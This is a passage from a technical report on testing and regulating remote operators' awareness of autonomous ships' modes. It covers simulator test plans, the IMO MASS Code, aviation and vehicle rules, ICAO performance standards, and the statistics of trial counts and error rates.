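| Typical time to acknowledge a routine report | 14 s | 6 s | 13 s |

The first version had the right number of alarms and calls but was much too easy. Its simulated callers hung up as soon as they had an answer, while real callers asked further questions. The testers added those questions in the revised version, and all four measures came within 10% of the real figures.

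Before collecting data, testers should set the largest acceptable difference between the test and real work. Finding no statistically significant difference isn't enough, because with only a few shifts to compare, even a large difference can go undetected. Testers should compare the busiest five minutes as well as whole hours, since a steady hour and an hour with one crisis can have the same average workload.

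A new control room has no real shifts to compare with the test. Testers can start by using shifts from the most similar control room in service, but they need to repeat the comparison once the new room is running, because staffing plans often change. At the National Academies workshop, Kathy Abbott of the Federal Aviation Administration pointed to the US Navy's littoral combat ships, which needed more people, and more senior people, than expected. Man and Persson, who study control centres for electric ferries, note that operators in these centres may have to supervise several vessels at once. If the number of vessels per operator goes up after the test, the test results no longer apply to the job.

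### How the nuclear industry tests control rooms

Nuclear power has a well-developed method for combining these conditions. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a guide called NUREG-0711 to review how a plant's designers have allowed for the people who will run it. One of the later steps is integrated system validation, in which trained crews operate the control room in a realistic simulator. This step tests whether the people, equipment and procedures work safely together, after separate checks of the displays and controls.

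The testers sample scenarios from a wide range of conditions, including normal operation, accidents, and failures of the instruments and displays. The sample also has to cover circumstances known to make people's work harder, such as heavy workload, sudden changes in workload, and fatigue. The guide warns against filling the test with scenarios that are easy to stage, familiar from textbooks, or likely to end well.

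The simulator must look like the control room, display the same information, and have controls that work the same way. The simulated plant must respond at the same speed as the real one. The crews should represent the people who will run the plant, so they should not include designers or hand-picked experts. A different crew tries out the test first, so that faults in the procedure don't spoil the results.

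Before the test, the team decides what to measure and what counts as good enough, so that no one can later dismiss a disappointing result as unimportant. The measures cover the state of the plant and the crew's task performance, situation awareness and workload. Some determine whether the design passes, while others help explain a failure. If a crew fails on one of the deciding measures, the team has to find and resolve the cause before the design can be accepted.

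Much of the nuclear method would work for remote operation. It is stronger than Boeing's test of MCAS, which used a simulator that did not reproduce the alerts that accompanied the fault. The method would still need some adjustment, because a nuclear crew looks after one plant from a room beside it, whereas a remote operator may have to manage several moving vehicles over a link that can fail. Nuclear crews also expect trouble when they enter a simulator, so the method does not reproduce the surprise of a real fault.

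### A test plan for the survey ship

Suppose the testers choose eight mode changes on the survey ship, two levels of load, three kinds of link and three times on watch. There are

8 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 144

combinations, which is too many to stage with enough operators. With careful selection, 24 are enough to include every possible pair of conditions at least once, for example each mode change with each kind of link. However, some problems need three or more conditions to coincide, as the 737 MAX crashes suggest, and a selection based on pairs may miss them. The testers should add those cases deliberately.

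These eight scenarios would make a reasonable core for the plan:

| Mode change | Load | Link | Time on watch | Where to test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route-following to fallback hold | Engine alarm on another ship | 40-second failure | First hour | Simulator, with a milder version at sea |
| All three ships to fallback hold | Three sets of alarms, with an instrument in the water from one ship | Shared satellite service fails | Fifth hour | Simulator |
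| Fallback hold to return | Almost nothing to do | Restored and steady | Last hour before dawn | Simulator, on a night shift |
| Ordered hold to route-following | Call from the survey manager | Good | Five minutes after a change of watch | Simulator, then at sea with a dummy instrument |
| Route-following to traffic avoidance | Routine calls | Two-second delay | After three quiet hours | Simulator |
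| Traffic avoidance to route-following | Light | Good | Second hour | At sea, in glare and in rain |
| Fallback hold to remote control | Harbour master on the radio | Replay of a poor recording | First hour | Simulator, then at sea at low speed |
| None, but the ship slows in a strong current | Busy | Repeated dropouts of less than 30 seconds | Whole watch | Simulator and at sea |

The last scenario tests whether operators intervene when nothing is wrong. The questions and staged commands stay the same across the plan so that testers can compare results.

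Most of the plan should be run in a simulator, because it would be dangerous to stage a near-collision with a real fishing boat or stop three real ships at once on a busy coast. A simulator also lets every operator face exactly the same event, which is not possible at sea. But it can only include what its builders thought of. If they gave the camera a clear picture in all weathers, testers will not discover that salt on the lens makes a stopped ship look as though it is moving.

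Testers need live trials for anything that depends on the real link, the real cameras or the ship's handling. They can make these trials reasonably safe by putting a crew on board who can take the helm, staying in a closed area and hanging a weight on the cable in place of the instrument. They should not tell the operator ashore when the event will happen.

Testers should run the milder scenarios both in the simulator and at sea, because the comparison shows how far to trust the simulator on the dangerous ones. If operators typically notice a fallback hold after 12 seconds in the simulator but 20 seconds at sea, the testers have to find out whether the extra time came from the link, the picture or the operators' other work before they adjust their other results. Adding eight seconds to every result could be too little, because each of these could cause a much longer delay when three ships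 stop at once.

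## What safety rules require beside navigation and link performance

Regulators may not require any of these simulator shifts and sea trials for the survey ship. Safety rules usually require designers to display the mode, and some require operators to pass an assessment about modes. Far fewer require anyone to test whether operators know the active mode while they work, and none of the rules described here states that requirement in full.

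### A code that is still voluntary

In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopted the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026), which covers ships that computers or people ashore can operate. The code has applied since 1 July 2026, but governments do not have to follow it, and its provisions for companies use the word "should". IMO expects a binding version by July 2030, in force from January 2032 (*New international framework will regulate ships*, 2026). Several governments think this timetable is unrealistic and would prefer 2036, according to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th Session* (2026).

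A voluntary code can still bind a particular ship. The government whose flag the ship flies, which the code calls the Administration, issues a safety certificate after confirming that the ship complies, and can attach conditions to the ship's operation. A company that needs the certificate must meet whatever requirements its Administration adopts from the code.

The code covers cargo ships, so a passenger ferry like the one in the Norwegian experiment falls outside it. For ships under 500 gross tonnage, IMO only invites governments to apply the code as far as practicable. A small survey ship would probably be in this group.

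### Four modes that count as one

The IMO code defines a mode of operation by whether the ship's functions are autonomous or remotely operated, and whether people are on board. By that definition, the survey ship is in the same mode when it follows a route, avoids traffic, holds position or returns, because in each case it runs itself with nobody aboard. Only remote control counts as a different mode. An operator could therefore name the ship's mode correctly under the code without knowing whether it was surveying or heading for harbour.

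The company has to describe the modes in a "concept of operations", the document on which the whole approval is based. It sets out the procedures and criteria for changing mode, which functions are autonomous, and who or what performs and supervises each function and where. The model record accompanying the certificate has a column for each function's supervisor, but none for how the supervisor learns that the mode has changed.

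Other provisions cover some of the finer changes. For the survey ship, they would work roughly like this:

| Change of mode | What people ashore should receive | What the code leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Route-following to traffic avoidance | An alert to the master if the ship has to deviate from its voyage plan | Whether stopping on the planned line is a deviation |
| Route-following to fallback hold | A notice and an alert | How prominent they must be |
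| Fallback hold to return | Notice that the ship is still in a fallback state | Whether leaving for harbour needs a notice of its own |
| Ordered hold to route-following | Nothing specific | Whether the screen must show that an instrument is in the water |
| Any mode to remote control | A clear indication of where control now lies | Whether operators must know what the ship will do if the link fails |

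The master is the person responsible for the ship and may be ashore. If the master and the operator at the screen are different people, an alert about the voyage plan could reach only one of them.

### Notice of a fallback state

A ship should be able to notify its remote operators when it is entering a fallback state and while it is in one. Under the chapter on alerts, an alert should also give the operator enough information to understand the consequences and decide what to do, and the display should show the cause on request. Together, these provisions nearly require the ship to report its mode, the reason for it and the next action. An assessor who applied them strictly would reject the old label "HOLD" and accept "LINK LOST: HOLDING, RETURN IN 6 MIN".

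These rules still require only that information be displayed. An assessor can confirm that an alert appears without finding out whether a busy operator notices it. Watchkeeper WK050's display also showed the automatic abort, and the crew appear to have missed it.

The certificate's record also has to list the conditions for entering each fallback state and what the ship does in that state, and a copy goes to the control room. The control room would therefore have the survey ship's ten-minute timer on paper, even though the operator's screen showed only HOLD.

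A ship that has lost its link can't send this notice. Under the code's chapter on remote operations, operators should be able to know the state of the connection, which partly deals with this problem.

Companies should also keep logs detailed enough to reconstruct the ship's operations, including automated decisions and remote commands. Testers can score an operator's answers against these logs. The minimum storage time is 30 days. If the link fails once every 100 hours, 30 days of continuous operation would include only about seven failures, so the company would have to keep its logs longer to study more.

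### "Ample time and sufficient information"

The strongest support for a mode-awareness requirement is in the chapter on operations. Under that chapter, crew and remote operators should have "ample time and sufficient information" to establish situational awareness, assume responsibility and take control. The code's definition of situational awareness follows Endsley's three levels and includes the condition of all relevant systems. On a literal reading, an operator who doesn't know why the survey ship stopped, or that it is about to leave, lacks the awareness the code is meant to make possible.

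The company must provide the time and information, but no provision requires it to check that operators became aware as a result. The code also doesn't define "ample". A company could argue that 60 seconds is ample because everyone given that long in the Norwegian ferry experiment took over in time, but a regulator could reply that some of those takeovers were inadequate.

Under the code, operators should also be able to interpret the system's outputs, verify its decisions where appropriate, and override it. They should "always be able and prepared to take over" without risk to the outcome. No control room could honestly promise this if three ships stopped at once. The provision is still useful to a regulator, because it prevents a company from claiming that a ship with good automatic safeguards needs no attentive operator. Under the code, companies should also design hazards out where possible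 and rely mainly on independent layers of protection for the rest. People who think safety shouldn't depend on operators' awareness would agree with this approach.

Under a further provision, on software, operators should receive information that is accurate, timely, sufficient and unambiguous. This provision is easier to test. Searching the design would be enough to show that the old HOLD label does not meet it.

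### The operators' part in validation

Under the code, remote operators should actively help validate the system in "real-case scenarios" before certification, to make sure it is usable in practice and operationally sound. The code does not specify how many operators should take part, how busy they should be, or whether anyone should record what they know. A company could probably comply by having two experienced operators try the system and comment on it.

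The verification and validation plan, which the Administration must approve, should consider eight subjects, including cybersecurity, incorrect inputs, system faults and fallback states, but not how well operators perform. Another document, the task allocation summary, should make it possible to evaluate operators' expected workload. That evaluation can reveal that a job is more than operators can handle before anyone builds the control room, but it is only an estimate, whereas the nuclear method measures workload and awareness during the test.

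The risk assessment gives regulators a better way to get evidence. Companies have to identify hazards and the measures that reduce them, and the validation plan should verify that those measures work. The code refers companies to STPA, among other methods, and to RBAT, a risk assessment tool from the European Maritime Safety Agency.

Suppose the survey ship's risk assessment relies on the operator to raise the instrument before pressing "resume route". That action is a safety measure, so the company should show that it works. It can do this by staging an ordered hold, but not by supplying a picture of the label. If the company would rather not test its operators, it can have the ship's system block the command while the instrument is in the water, and test that block. A regulator could require one or the other under the current text.

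### When a second ship arrives

An approval that assumes one ship per operator can become outdated without any change to the ship. In the IMO code's example, an Administration that has approved a control room's operators for one ship may need to review its assumptions when the company adds another. The word "may" leaves this decision to the Administration, which can also decide how much of the risk assessment the company has to repeat.

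Other provisions make it hard for a control room to add a ship unnoticed. The control room needs a separate certificate and minimum staffing document for each ship it operates. If it operates several, it also needs a master watchkeeping plan approved by every government that issued one of the staffing documents. A control room whose three ships fly different flags would therefore need three governments to approve its plan.

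These approvals concern staffing and tasks, and all of them could be granted without anyone measuring whether operators still notice mode changes with the extra ship on their screens. In the Norwegian experiment, more ferries and heavier traffic made timely takeovers much less likely when operators had little time.

The alert system should sort alerts by ship and let an operator pass one ship's alerts to another desk. Abnormal conditions that affect more than one ship should count as alarms. If the shared satellite service failed and all three ships stopped, the operator would get an alarm, but it might not show which ship had an instrument in the water.

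### What the link has that the operator doesn't

The code has separate chapters on navigation, connectivity and remote operations, but none on mode awareness. The difference is clearest in what a company has to write down and then check.

| Subject | Main duty | What the company writes down | What someone checks in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | Follow a safe route, avoid collisions and allow an immediate override | A voyage plan that the master approves, with limits on deviation | Progress against the plan |
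| Connectivity | Provide an adequate link that keeps its capacity after any single failure | Requirements for each stage of the voyage and each mode | Performance against those requirements |
| Remote operations | Let operators know the link's status, which systems they can control and who has control | The conditions for transferring control | The present place of control |
| Mode awareness | Give time, information and notice of fallback states | The modes, the criteria for changing them and the fallback responses | Nothing specific |

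None of these chapters sets a number for the subjects in the table. A company proposes how much delay its link may have, and the Administration accepts or rejects the figure. Once they agree on a limit, such as half a second, anyone can measure the link and see whether it complies. No such limit exists for how often operators may be wrong about the mode, so nobody can tell whether a control room has become worse.

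The navigation chapter's requirement to maintain situational awareness applies to the navigation system and does not cover the operator's understanding. The software or remote equipment must monitor its surroundings, analyse them and predict what comes next.

Remote operations is the closest of the three. Operators should be able to know the items in the table, and also when conditions on the ship or in the control room are outside safe operating limits. A ship can meet such a requirement if its design and arrangements have the listed features, so a good display may be sufficient evidence. The list also omits which autonomous mode the ship is in, why it is in that mode and what it will do next.

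Saudi Arabia proposed including human-automation interaction in the code, but the Maritime Safety Committee preferred to consider it during the experience-building phase, a trial period after adoption. The Cook Islands said the draft took too little account of the people involved. The working group then ran out of time to discuss how the trial period should work, so IMO will return to that question in December 2026.

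The December meeting is due to design a reporting form and choose what data it will collect. A field for commands that suited a mode other than the active one would take little work to add, since ships should already log commands and modes. Without such data, the people drafting the binding code will know how often links failed during the trial period but not how often operators misunderstood what the ship did next.

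### An examination in modes

The UK government's *Remote Operator Training and Certification Framework* sets requirements for the operator instead of the ship. Its tables list what remote operators must know and do, with a standard for judging each item. Operators must explain the different modes of operation and control, and the standard is that "the mode of operation is correctly identified". They must also recognise when a vessel has entered a safe state, record it, explain what to do next and recover the vessel.

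This comes closer to requiring proof of knowledge than anything in the IMO code's equipment chapters. However, the evidence for each item can come from any one or more of an approved training programme, simulator training, practical training or an examination. Someone could meet the standard on modes by describing them correctly in a classroom, without having to identify which one is active on a working ship.

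Recognising entry into a safe state is a better test because it concerns an event. But an examiner could tell the candidate that a ship has stopped and ask them to name its state, so the candidate would not have to notice the change. The tables require operators to recognise "promptly" when a poor connection affects a navigational watch, but the item on safe states does not include that word. Neither item sets a time limit or workload.

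A competence standard has legal force only where a regulator or employer makes the qualification a condition of the job. Even then, a certificate covers the operator and doesn't show that a particular control room is safe. For example, an operator could qualify on a ship whose screen shows a countdown and start work the next week on one whose screen shows only HOLD.

The IMO code also requires remote operators to demonstrate their knowledge and proficiency, and refers to the existing international standards for seafarers. IMO plans to write guidance on operator training during the trial period and binding standards later.

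### Airliners: the duty to show

US rules for large aircraft have separate requirements for displaying the mode and for showing that crews can use the display. Section 25.1329 of the federal aviation regulations (14 CFR) requires the autopilot and related systems to indicate the current mode, any mode that is armed to take over, and changes between modes, including those the system makes by itself. The rule sensibly does not accept the position of a switch as an indication, because a switch shows what the pilot selected, which may not be what the autopilot is doing.

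The same section requires a design that minimises crew errors and confusion about the system's behaviour. It does not explicitly require the display to show why the system is in a particular mode. In the NASA study, the autopilot that climbed past 5,000 feet could have surprised its captain even if it had indicated every mode correctly.

Section 25.1302, added in 2013, covers crew error more broadly. The manufacturer must show that trained crews can safely perform all the tasks the equipment is intended for. The equipment must behave predictably and unambiguously and, as far as practicable, let crews manage the errors they can reasonably be expected to make. Both sections are law, so a manufacturer must comply with them to get a new airliner design certified in the US.

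The words "must show" make this rule stronger than the IMO code, but meeting it doesn't always require a trial with pilots. In its guidance, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts several kinds of evidence, including comparisons with an earlier design, analysis and simulator tests, and expects more for new or complex equipment. There is no required score for mode awareness. The rule is written for crews seated on a flight deck, so its wording doesn't cover a control station on the ground.

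Small drones in the US come under a separate set of rules, Part 107. The pilot normally has to keep the aircraft in sight, but a company can apply for a waiver to fly it out of sight by showing that it can operate safely. Before each flight, the pilot has to make sure that the control links work. Part 107 doesn't require a similar check that the pilot can tell which mode the aircraft is in, although the FAA could make this a condition of a waiver.

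In August 2025 the FAA proposed rules, Part 108, to make drone flights beyond the operator's sight routine. Under the proposal, manufacturers would declare that their aircraft meet industry standards accepted by the FAA. Those standards would largely determine how much evidence about operators the manufacturers had to produce.

### Cars and weapons

UN Regulation No. 157, adopted in 2020, covers cars that keep their lane by themselves while a driver sits behind the wheel. The car has to show whether the system is active and warn the driver to take over, normally at least ten seconds before it starts to bring itself to a stop. It also has to monitor whether the driver is available, for example from eye movements or use of the controls. This monitoring gives evidence that the driver is alert, but an alert driver can still be wrong about the mode. Manufacturers that seek approval under the regulation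 have to meet these requirements and support their case with documents and tests of the car.

Since 2021, Germany's Road Traffic Act has required a driverless vehicle to have a "technical supervisor", a person who can remotely approve a manoeuvre or switch off the automated driving. The vehicle must signal its operating status and give the supervisor enough time to make any decision it needs. It must also reject a manoeuvre that would endanger people.

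The supervisor has a legal duty to evaluate the status signals and act on them. This goes further than requiring a display, because a supervisor who ignores the signals breaks the law. But while the duty makes the supervisor responsible for understanding the vehicle, it does not require the company to show in tests that a typical supervisor can do so.

The US military's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, addresses operators' understanding more directly. The January 2023 edition requires interfaces that trained operators can readily understand and that give feedback on the system's status. Training must ensure that operators and commanders understand what the system's autonomy can and can't do in realistic conditions, and the weapon must go through realistic operational tests. The directive is internal policy binding on the US armed forces, and it sets no pass mark for whether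 operators know the mode. Still, testers could cite it to justify questioning operators during those tests, as Green and colleagues recommend.

### Who sets the pass mark

There is a strong case for rules that state a goal and leave the method open, because this field changes fast. If the IMO code had required every ship to display one of five named modes, a company that had removed separate modes, so that each command always had the same effect, would have had to put them back on the screen to comply. A fixed time limit that suited one ship could be dangerous or pointless for another, since a ferry in a canal and a loaded tanker in open water need different amounts of warning. During the committee's discussions, some governments warned against creating barriers while the technology and experience with it are still developing.

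Under the IMO code, the company and the Administration agree on the criteria for evaluating the ship and on a plan for the assessment, so the standard a ship must meet is negotiable. One Administration might require a trial with 30 operators, while another might accept a description of the display. Companies know their systems far better than the officials who review them, and the committee heard that many developing countries lack the technical experts to oversee autonomous ships. A ship that changes flag needs a new certificate, which lets a stricter government reassess it but also gives an owner some reason to look for a more lenient government.

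Under the code's general standard, an autonomous ship should be as safe as people expect a conventional ship to be. This does little to narrow the negotiation, because regulators can compare the two on collisions or groundings but have no comparable figure for how often a crew on board misunderstands the ship's mode.

The committee's description of the IMO code suggests that prescriptive rules can have the same problem as goal-based ones. It calls the first two parts prescriptive and only the third goal-based, yet the phrase "ample time and sufficient information" is in the second part. Section 25.1302 also leaves the design open, but it puts the burden of proof on the manufacturer. The IMO code mainly lacks a clear statement of what the company has to prove about its operators.

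One sentence in the binding code could require the company to show that representative operators, at the highest workload the approval allows, know the ship's current mode, the reason for it and the next action in time to act. This wording would leave companies free to choose the display, the number of modes and the test method. The company and the Administration would still have to agree on how much time is enough and how many errors are too many, and they should do so before testing begins.

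## Setting a time limit and an error rate, and showing that they are met

Aviation authorities have already agreed on time and error limits for navigation and radio links, and one of these limits applies to the pilot. People who run remote control rooms could use much of the same method, although it is harder to specify a person's performance than a radio's.

### What a performance standard contains

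The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for civil aviation, sets how well an aircraft must navigate but leaves open much of how it does so. ICAO's *Performance-based Navigation (PBN) Manual* (2013) describes the required performance using four properties. Accuracy limits how far the aircraft may be from its intended path. Integrity limits how often the system may give wrong information without a warning. Continuity is the chance that the system keeps working through an operation it has begun, and availability is the share of time it is ready for use.

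ICAO's older *Manual on Required Navigation Performance (RNP)* defined accuracy as staying within the limit for 95% of the flight time on any part of any single flight. An airline therefore could not make up for one badly equipped aircraft with good results from the rest of its fleet.

To decide how far apart routes have to be, airspace planners consider the four properties, how busy the routes are, and whether a controller could step in. The same accuracy may therefore be enough on a quiet route with radar coverage but too little on a busy route without it.

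For links, transaction time replaces accuracy. It covers the whole exchange, from the controller's text instruction to the pilot's reply. The RCP 240 specification requires 95% of exchanges to finish within 210 seconds and 99.9% within 240. The service must be available 99.9% of the time, which allows about 520 minutes of unplanned outages a year, and may malfunction no more than once in 100,000 flight hours. These values come from draft guidance attached to ICAO's *Proposals for the amendment of Annexes 4, 6* (2015). The final version is ICAO's *Performance-based Communication and Surveillance (PBCS) Manual (Doc 9869)* (2017).

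The ground system warns the controller when a reply is overdue. The controller has to switch to another procedure once the 240 seconds are up, according to the aviation website Code7700.

### Sixty seconds for the pilot

The draft guidance divides the 240 seconds among the people and equipment involved. It does the same for RCP 400, a looser specification. These are the shares at the 99.9% level:

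| Part of the exchange | RCP 240 | RCP 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Controller issues the instruction and receives the reply | 30 s | 30 s |
| Ground system | 15 s | 15 s |
| Network, both directions | 120 s | 280 s |
| Aircraft system | 15 s | 15 s |
| Pilot recognises the instruction and responds | 60 s | 60 s |
| Total | 240 s | 400 s |

RCP 400 allows the network 160 seconds more than RCP 240 does, but it gives the pilot no extra time. Planners can accept the longer total by keeping aircraft further apart.

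The pilot also gets 60 seconds at the 95% level, where the equipment gets less time than in the table. Real response times vary, so the slowest pilot in 1,000 would take longer than the slowest in 20. The 60 seconds is therefore a limit that planners chose rather than a description of how pilots behave.

Airlines meet the limit through procedures and training, and manufacturers demonstrate that the cockpit equipment allows it. Air traffic services can then check it from their logs. In ICAO's own example, an instruction goes out at 03:43:25 and an automatic acknowledgement comes back ten seconds later. The pilot's reply leaves the aircraft at 03:44:15 and arrives at 03:44:45, so the exchange takes 80 seconds. The reply spent 30 seconds in transit, and half of the acknowledgement's round trip gives five seconds for the instruction to reach the aircraft:

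pilot's time = 80 − (10/2 + 30) = 45 seconds

The method shows when the pilot agreed, which may be before the pilot fully understood. It also counts only exchanges in which the pilot's single reply was a promise to comply. It leaves out exchanges in which the pilot refused or first asked for time to think, so the statistics omit some of the slowest decisions. A control room that copies the method should include these exchanges.

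Pilots have much less time to respond to a collision-avoidance alert. *Pilot TCAS RA compliance tool* allows them five seconds to start the manoeuvre and classifies what they did, with categories that include no response, a weak response and a response in the opposite direction. A remote control room needs similar distinctions, because pressing "resume route" when the ship should stop is worse than pressing nothing.

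The FAA's *AC 90-117* (2017), which gives US guidance on data link communications, counts human performance as part of the required performance. Once the criteria are set, regulators can assess both the people and the equipment in an operation against them.

### How a person differs from a radio

The properties of a link have rough equivalents for a remote operator:

| Property | For a link | For a remote operator |
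|---|---|---|
| Transaction time | Time from instruction to reply | Time from the new mode's appearance on the screen to the right command |
| Continuity | The exchange finishes before it expires | The operator acts before the deadline, even on a bad day |
| Availability | The link is working | Someone is at the desk and free to deal with this ship |
| Integrity | Errors don't go undetected | The operator isn't confidently wrong about the mode |

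The comparison works well for time, since a second of thought and a second of satellite delay count against the same deadline. It is weakest for integrity, because equipment can check each message and reject a damaged one, but nothing similar detects an operator's wrong belief. Testing also could not show that an operator malfunctions only once in 100,000 hours, because that would take about 300,000 hours without a failure, or 34 years of continuous testing.

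Operators' performance also varies more than a radio's. It improves with practice, gets worse with fatigue, can change with the time of day, and can differ greatly from one operator to another. Operators may also change their behaviour because someone is timing them. A pilot who knows about the 60-second limit might agree to an instruction before reading all of it. A limit for operators therefore has to specify their training, their workload and the time of day, and testers need to check what operators understood as well as how fast they were.

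### Forty seconds on the survey ship

Suppose the survey ship has stopped for a fishing boat. While it waits, a dive boat calls the control room to report divers in the water further along the survey line. The ship's sensors can't detect the divers. The operator means to order a hold before the ship moves off, but first turns to an alarm on another ship. The fishing boat moves away, and the survey ship goes back to route-following by itself. It will reach the divers in 60 seconds.

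| Stage | Time needed | Seconds after the mode change |
|---|---|---|
| The new mode reaches the operator's screen | 3 s | 0 to 3 |
| The operator notices, understands and orders a hold | 40 s | 3 to 43 |
| The command reaches the ship | 1 s | 43 to 44 |
| The ship stops | 16 s | 44 to 60 |

Only the operator's share is not a measurement. It is what remains after the others:

60 − 3 − 1 − 16 = 40 seconds

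Engineers should measure the other three in poor conditions, because a ship with the current behind it may need more than 16 seconds to stop. Testers then have to find out whether operators can do their part in 40 seconds.

Operators can meet the time limit on average and still miss it often, because response times usually cluster together with a long tail of slow ones. Suppose the limit is 40 seconds, half of all responses take less than 22 seconds, and the natural logarithms of the times follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5. The average is then about 25 seconds, but 12% of responses take longer than 40 seconds. The limit would have to be 50 seconds to cover 95% of responses.

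A slower link makes this worse. Each extra second of delay in both directions takes two seconds from the operator:

| Extra delay each way | Time left for the operator | Average time needed | Late responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 s | 25 s | 12% |
| 2 s | 36 s | 25 s | 16% |
| 5 s | 30 s | 25 s | 27% |

The average fits in every row, even the one in which more than a quarter of responses come too late.

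To get 95% of responses within 40 seconds, the company would have to cut the typical response time from 22 seconds to less than 18. It could also give operators more time by having the ship always move off at half speed. The ship would then take 120 seconds to reach the divers, which would leave the operator 100 seconds to respond. On the same assumptions, about 0.1% of responses would be late.

### Waiting for the ship to change mode

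The 40-second figure is based on the assumption that the ship obeys the first command. Designers shouldn't count on this, as the documentation for Autoware, open-source software for self-driving vehicles, shows. Its page */vehicle/status/control_mode* warns of an "inevitable latency" between a request for a new mode and a report that the vehicle is in it. The page doesn't give the length of the delay, so anyone using the software has to measure it on their own vehicle. Some vehicles also don't report directly that a person has taken over the controls, so the software has to infer this by comparing its commands with the vehicle's movements, which can take longer.

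Autoware's *Operation mode* describes a flag that is on while the mode is changing. The software can't always guarantee safety during that time, so the operator who requested the change has to ensure it. If the change doesn't complete, Autoware returns to the previous mode. If a ship's control system worked this way, an operator who ordered a hold and then turned to another screen might not discover that the ship had kept going.

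Leaving time for a second attempt takes up a large part of the operator's share of the time limit. Suppose a command takes one second to arrive, the ship abandons the mode change after two more, and the report of the failure takes three seconds to reach the screen. If the operator then needs four seconds to see it and resend the command, the second command leaves ten seconds after the first. The first command would have to leave by the 33rd second, which gives the operator 30 seconds instead of 40.

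### A requirement with the numbers in it

A regulator or company could write the requirement like this:

> Within 40 seconds of a change in the ship's mode appearing on the screen, the remote operator shall take the correct action, or leave the controls alone if no action is needed. When asked immediately after acting, or at 40 seconds if no action was needed, the operator shall correctly state the ship's mode, the reason for it and the ship's next action. A late, wrong or missing response or answer is a failure. The company shall show with 95% confidence that operators fail in fewer than 5% of cases. This applies to operators with the company's normal training who are supervising three ships, at the workload of the busiest 5% of hours and at any point in an eight-hour watch. The new mode shall take 3 seconds to reach the screen, and a command shall take 1 second to reach the ship.

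Each part closes a loophole:

| Part of the requirement | What a company could do without it |
|---|---|
| Mode, reason and next action | Pass operators who can read HOLD but don't know that the ship is about to leave |
| Deadline | Count operators who work out what is happening after the ship has reached the divers |
| Conditions | Test well-rested operators with one ship each |
| Error rate | Call any result good enough |
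| Confidence | Claim that operators never fail after three good trials |
| Definition of a failure | Drop slow responses from the results |

The 40-second limit is based on one hazard, so other mode changes may need different limits. For example, an operator has ten minutes before a fallback hold ends.

The right error rate depends on how often operators face the danger and what else could prevent harm, much as the spacing of air routes depends on traffic and on controllers. Suppose that the ship sets off towards divers twice a year, that operators fail 5% of the time, and that the dive boat can stop the ship with an emergency radio signal in nine out of ten of the remaining cases. The expected number of accidents a year is

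2 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.01

or one in 100 years. A company with 50 such ships would expect one every two years, which nobody would accept. It would need better operators, a better safeguard or a ship that doesn't move off by itself.

### How many trials are enough

If operators really failed 5% of the time, the chance that they would get through n independent trials without a failure would be 0.95ⁿ. This first falls below 5% at 59 trials:

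0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.0485

A run of 59 trials without a failure therefore supports an error rate below 5% with 95% confidence. Supporting a rate below 1% takes 299. Testers can allow some failures if they run more trials:

| Failures allowed | Trials to support a rate below 5% | Trials to support a rate below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |

Even a good control room could easily fail the shortest test, which requires 59 trials without a failure. If its operators fail 2% of the time, it has only a 30% chance of passing. A test with 181 trials and up to four failures allowed gives the same assurance, and this control room would have about a 70% chance of passing it. Testers have to choose between these plans before they start, because a company that could keep adding trials until the figures looked right would have a better chance of passing by luck.

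Late responses count as failures, so the same trials also show that at least 95% of responses come within the deadline. This inference doesn't depend on the shape of the tail of the response-time distribution.

The result applies to the mix of events in the test, not to each event separately. If 15 operators each face eight different mode changes, each change gets only 15 trials. Even if no operator fails on a given change, those trials support only the claim that its error rate is below 18%. A mode change that could kill someone should therefore get many more trials than the others.

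### When 120 trials count as 50

The minimum of 59 trials applies only if the trials are independent. Eight results from the same operator are not independent, because someone who misunderstands the fallback state will probably get several events wrong. If fifteen operators each respond to eight events, the resulting 120 trials therefore cannot be treated as twice the number needed.

Statisticians describe this with a correlation, here written ρ, between the results of the same operator. It is 0 if knowing how an operator did on one event says nothing about the next, and 1 if each operator always passes or always fails. With m events per operator, the number of independent trials that would carry about the same information is

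effective trials = total trials / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

For a correlation of 0.2, this gives

120 / (1 + 7 × 0.2) = 50

Even without a failure, these 120 trials would support only a rate below about 5.8%.

Even a correlation of 0.2 makes a test with no failures much more likely. That correlation is roughly what would result if four-fifths of operators never failed and the rest failed a quarter of the time, for an average failure rate of 5%. A group of 15 would get through all 120 trials without a failure about 5% of the time, compared with 0.2% if the trials were independent, mostly because a small group may happen to include few or no weak operators.

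Adding operators helps more than adding events:

| Operators | Events each | Total trials | Effective trials at ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 8 | 120 | 50 |
| 15 | 15 | 225 | 59 |
| 18 | 8 | 144 | 60 |
| 30 | 4 | 120 | 75 |
| 60 | 2 | 120 | 100 |

A company with a dozen operators would need 236 events from each of them to reach 59 effective trials. After that many, the operators would be so practised at the test that their results might not reflect how they perform on the job. The company could instead pool its results with other companies that use the same displays and training, or make a weaker claim. Eight events from each of the twelve operators, with no failures, would support a claim that the error rate is below about 7%.

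The formula is an approximation, and it depends on a correlation that the test may not reveal. If nobody fails, the results don't show how failures cluster. Testers can get some idea from response times, which show how much operators differ even when all of them pass. Otherwise, they should assume a cautious value for the correlation and report that it is an assumption.

A group of operators can also have an acceptable average error rate while one of them fails dangerously often. ICAO's older accuracy rule applied to every flight, but a similar rule for operators would require at least 59 trials from each. A rough check is more practical, such as retraining and retesting anyone who fails two or more of the eight events. This would identify 63% of operators who fail a quarter of the time, and only 1% of those who fail 2% of the time.

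### After a software update

A test result applies to the software that the operators used in the test. ICAO's *Guidance Material for End-to-End Safety and Performance Monitoring of Air Traffic Service* (2024), written for the Asia-Pacific region, gives three reasons to keep monitoring a link after its approval: performance can get worse over time, traffic can increase, and equipment or procedures can change. The guidance covers only the technical side of the link, but all three reasons apply to operators too.

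An update can cause more trouble for experienced operators than for new ones. If it shortens the survey ship's fallback hold from ten minutes to five, new operators learn the five-minute rule from the start, but someone who has worked with the old rule for two years may still confidently expect ten.

Before each release, engineers can run the model checker again and list every mode, label and timer that differs from the previous version. This list shows which trials to repeat:

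| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
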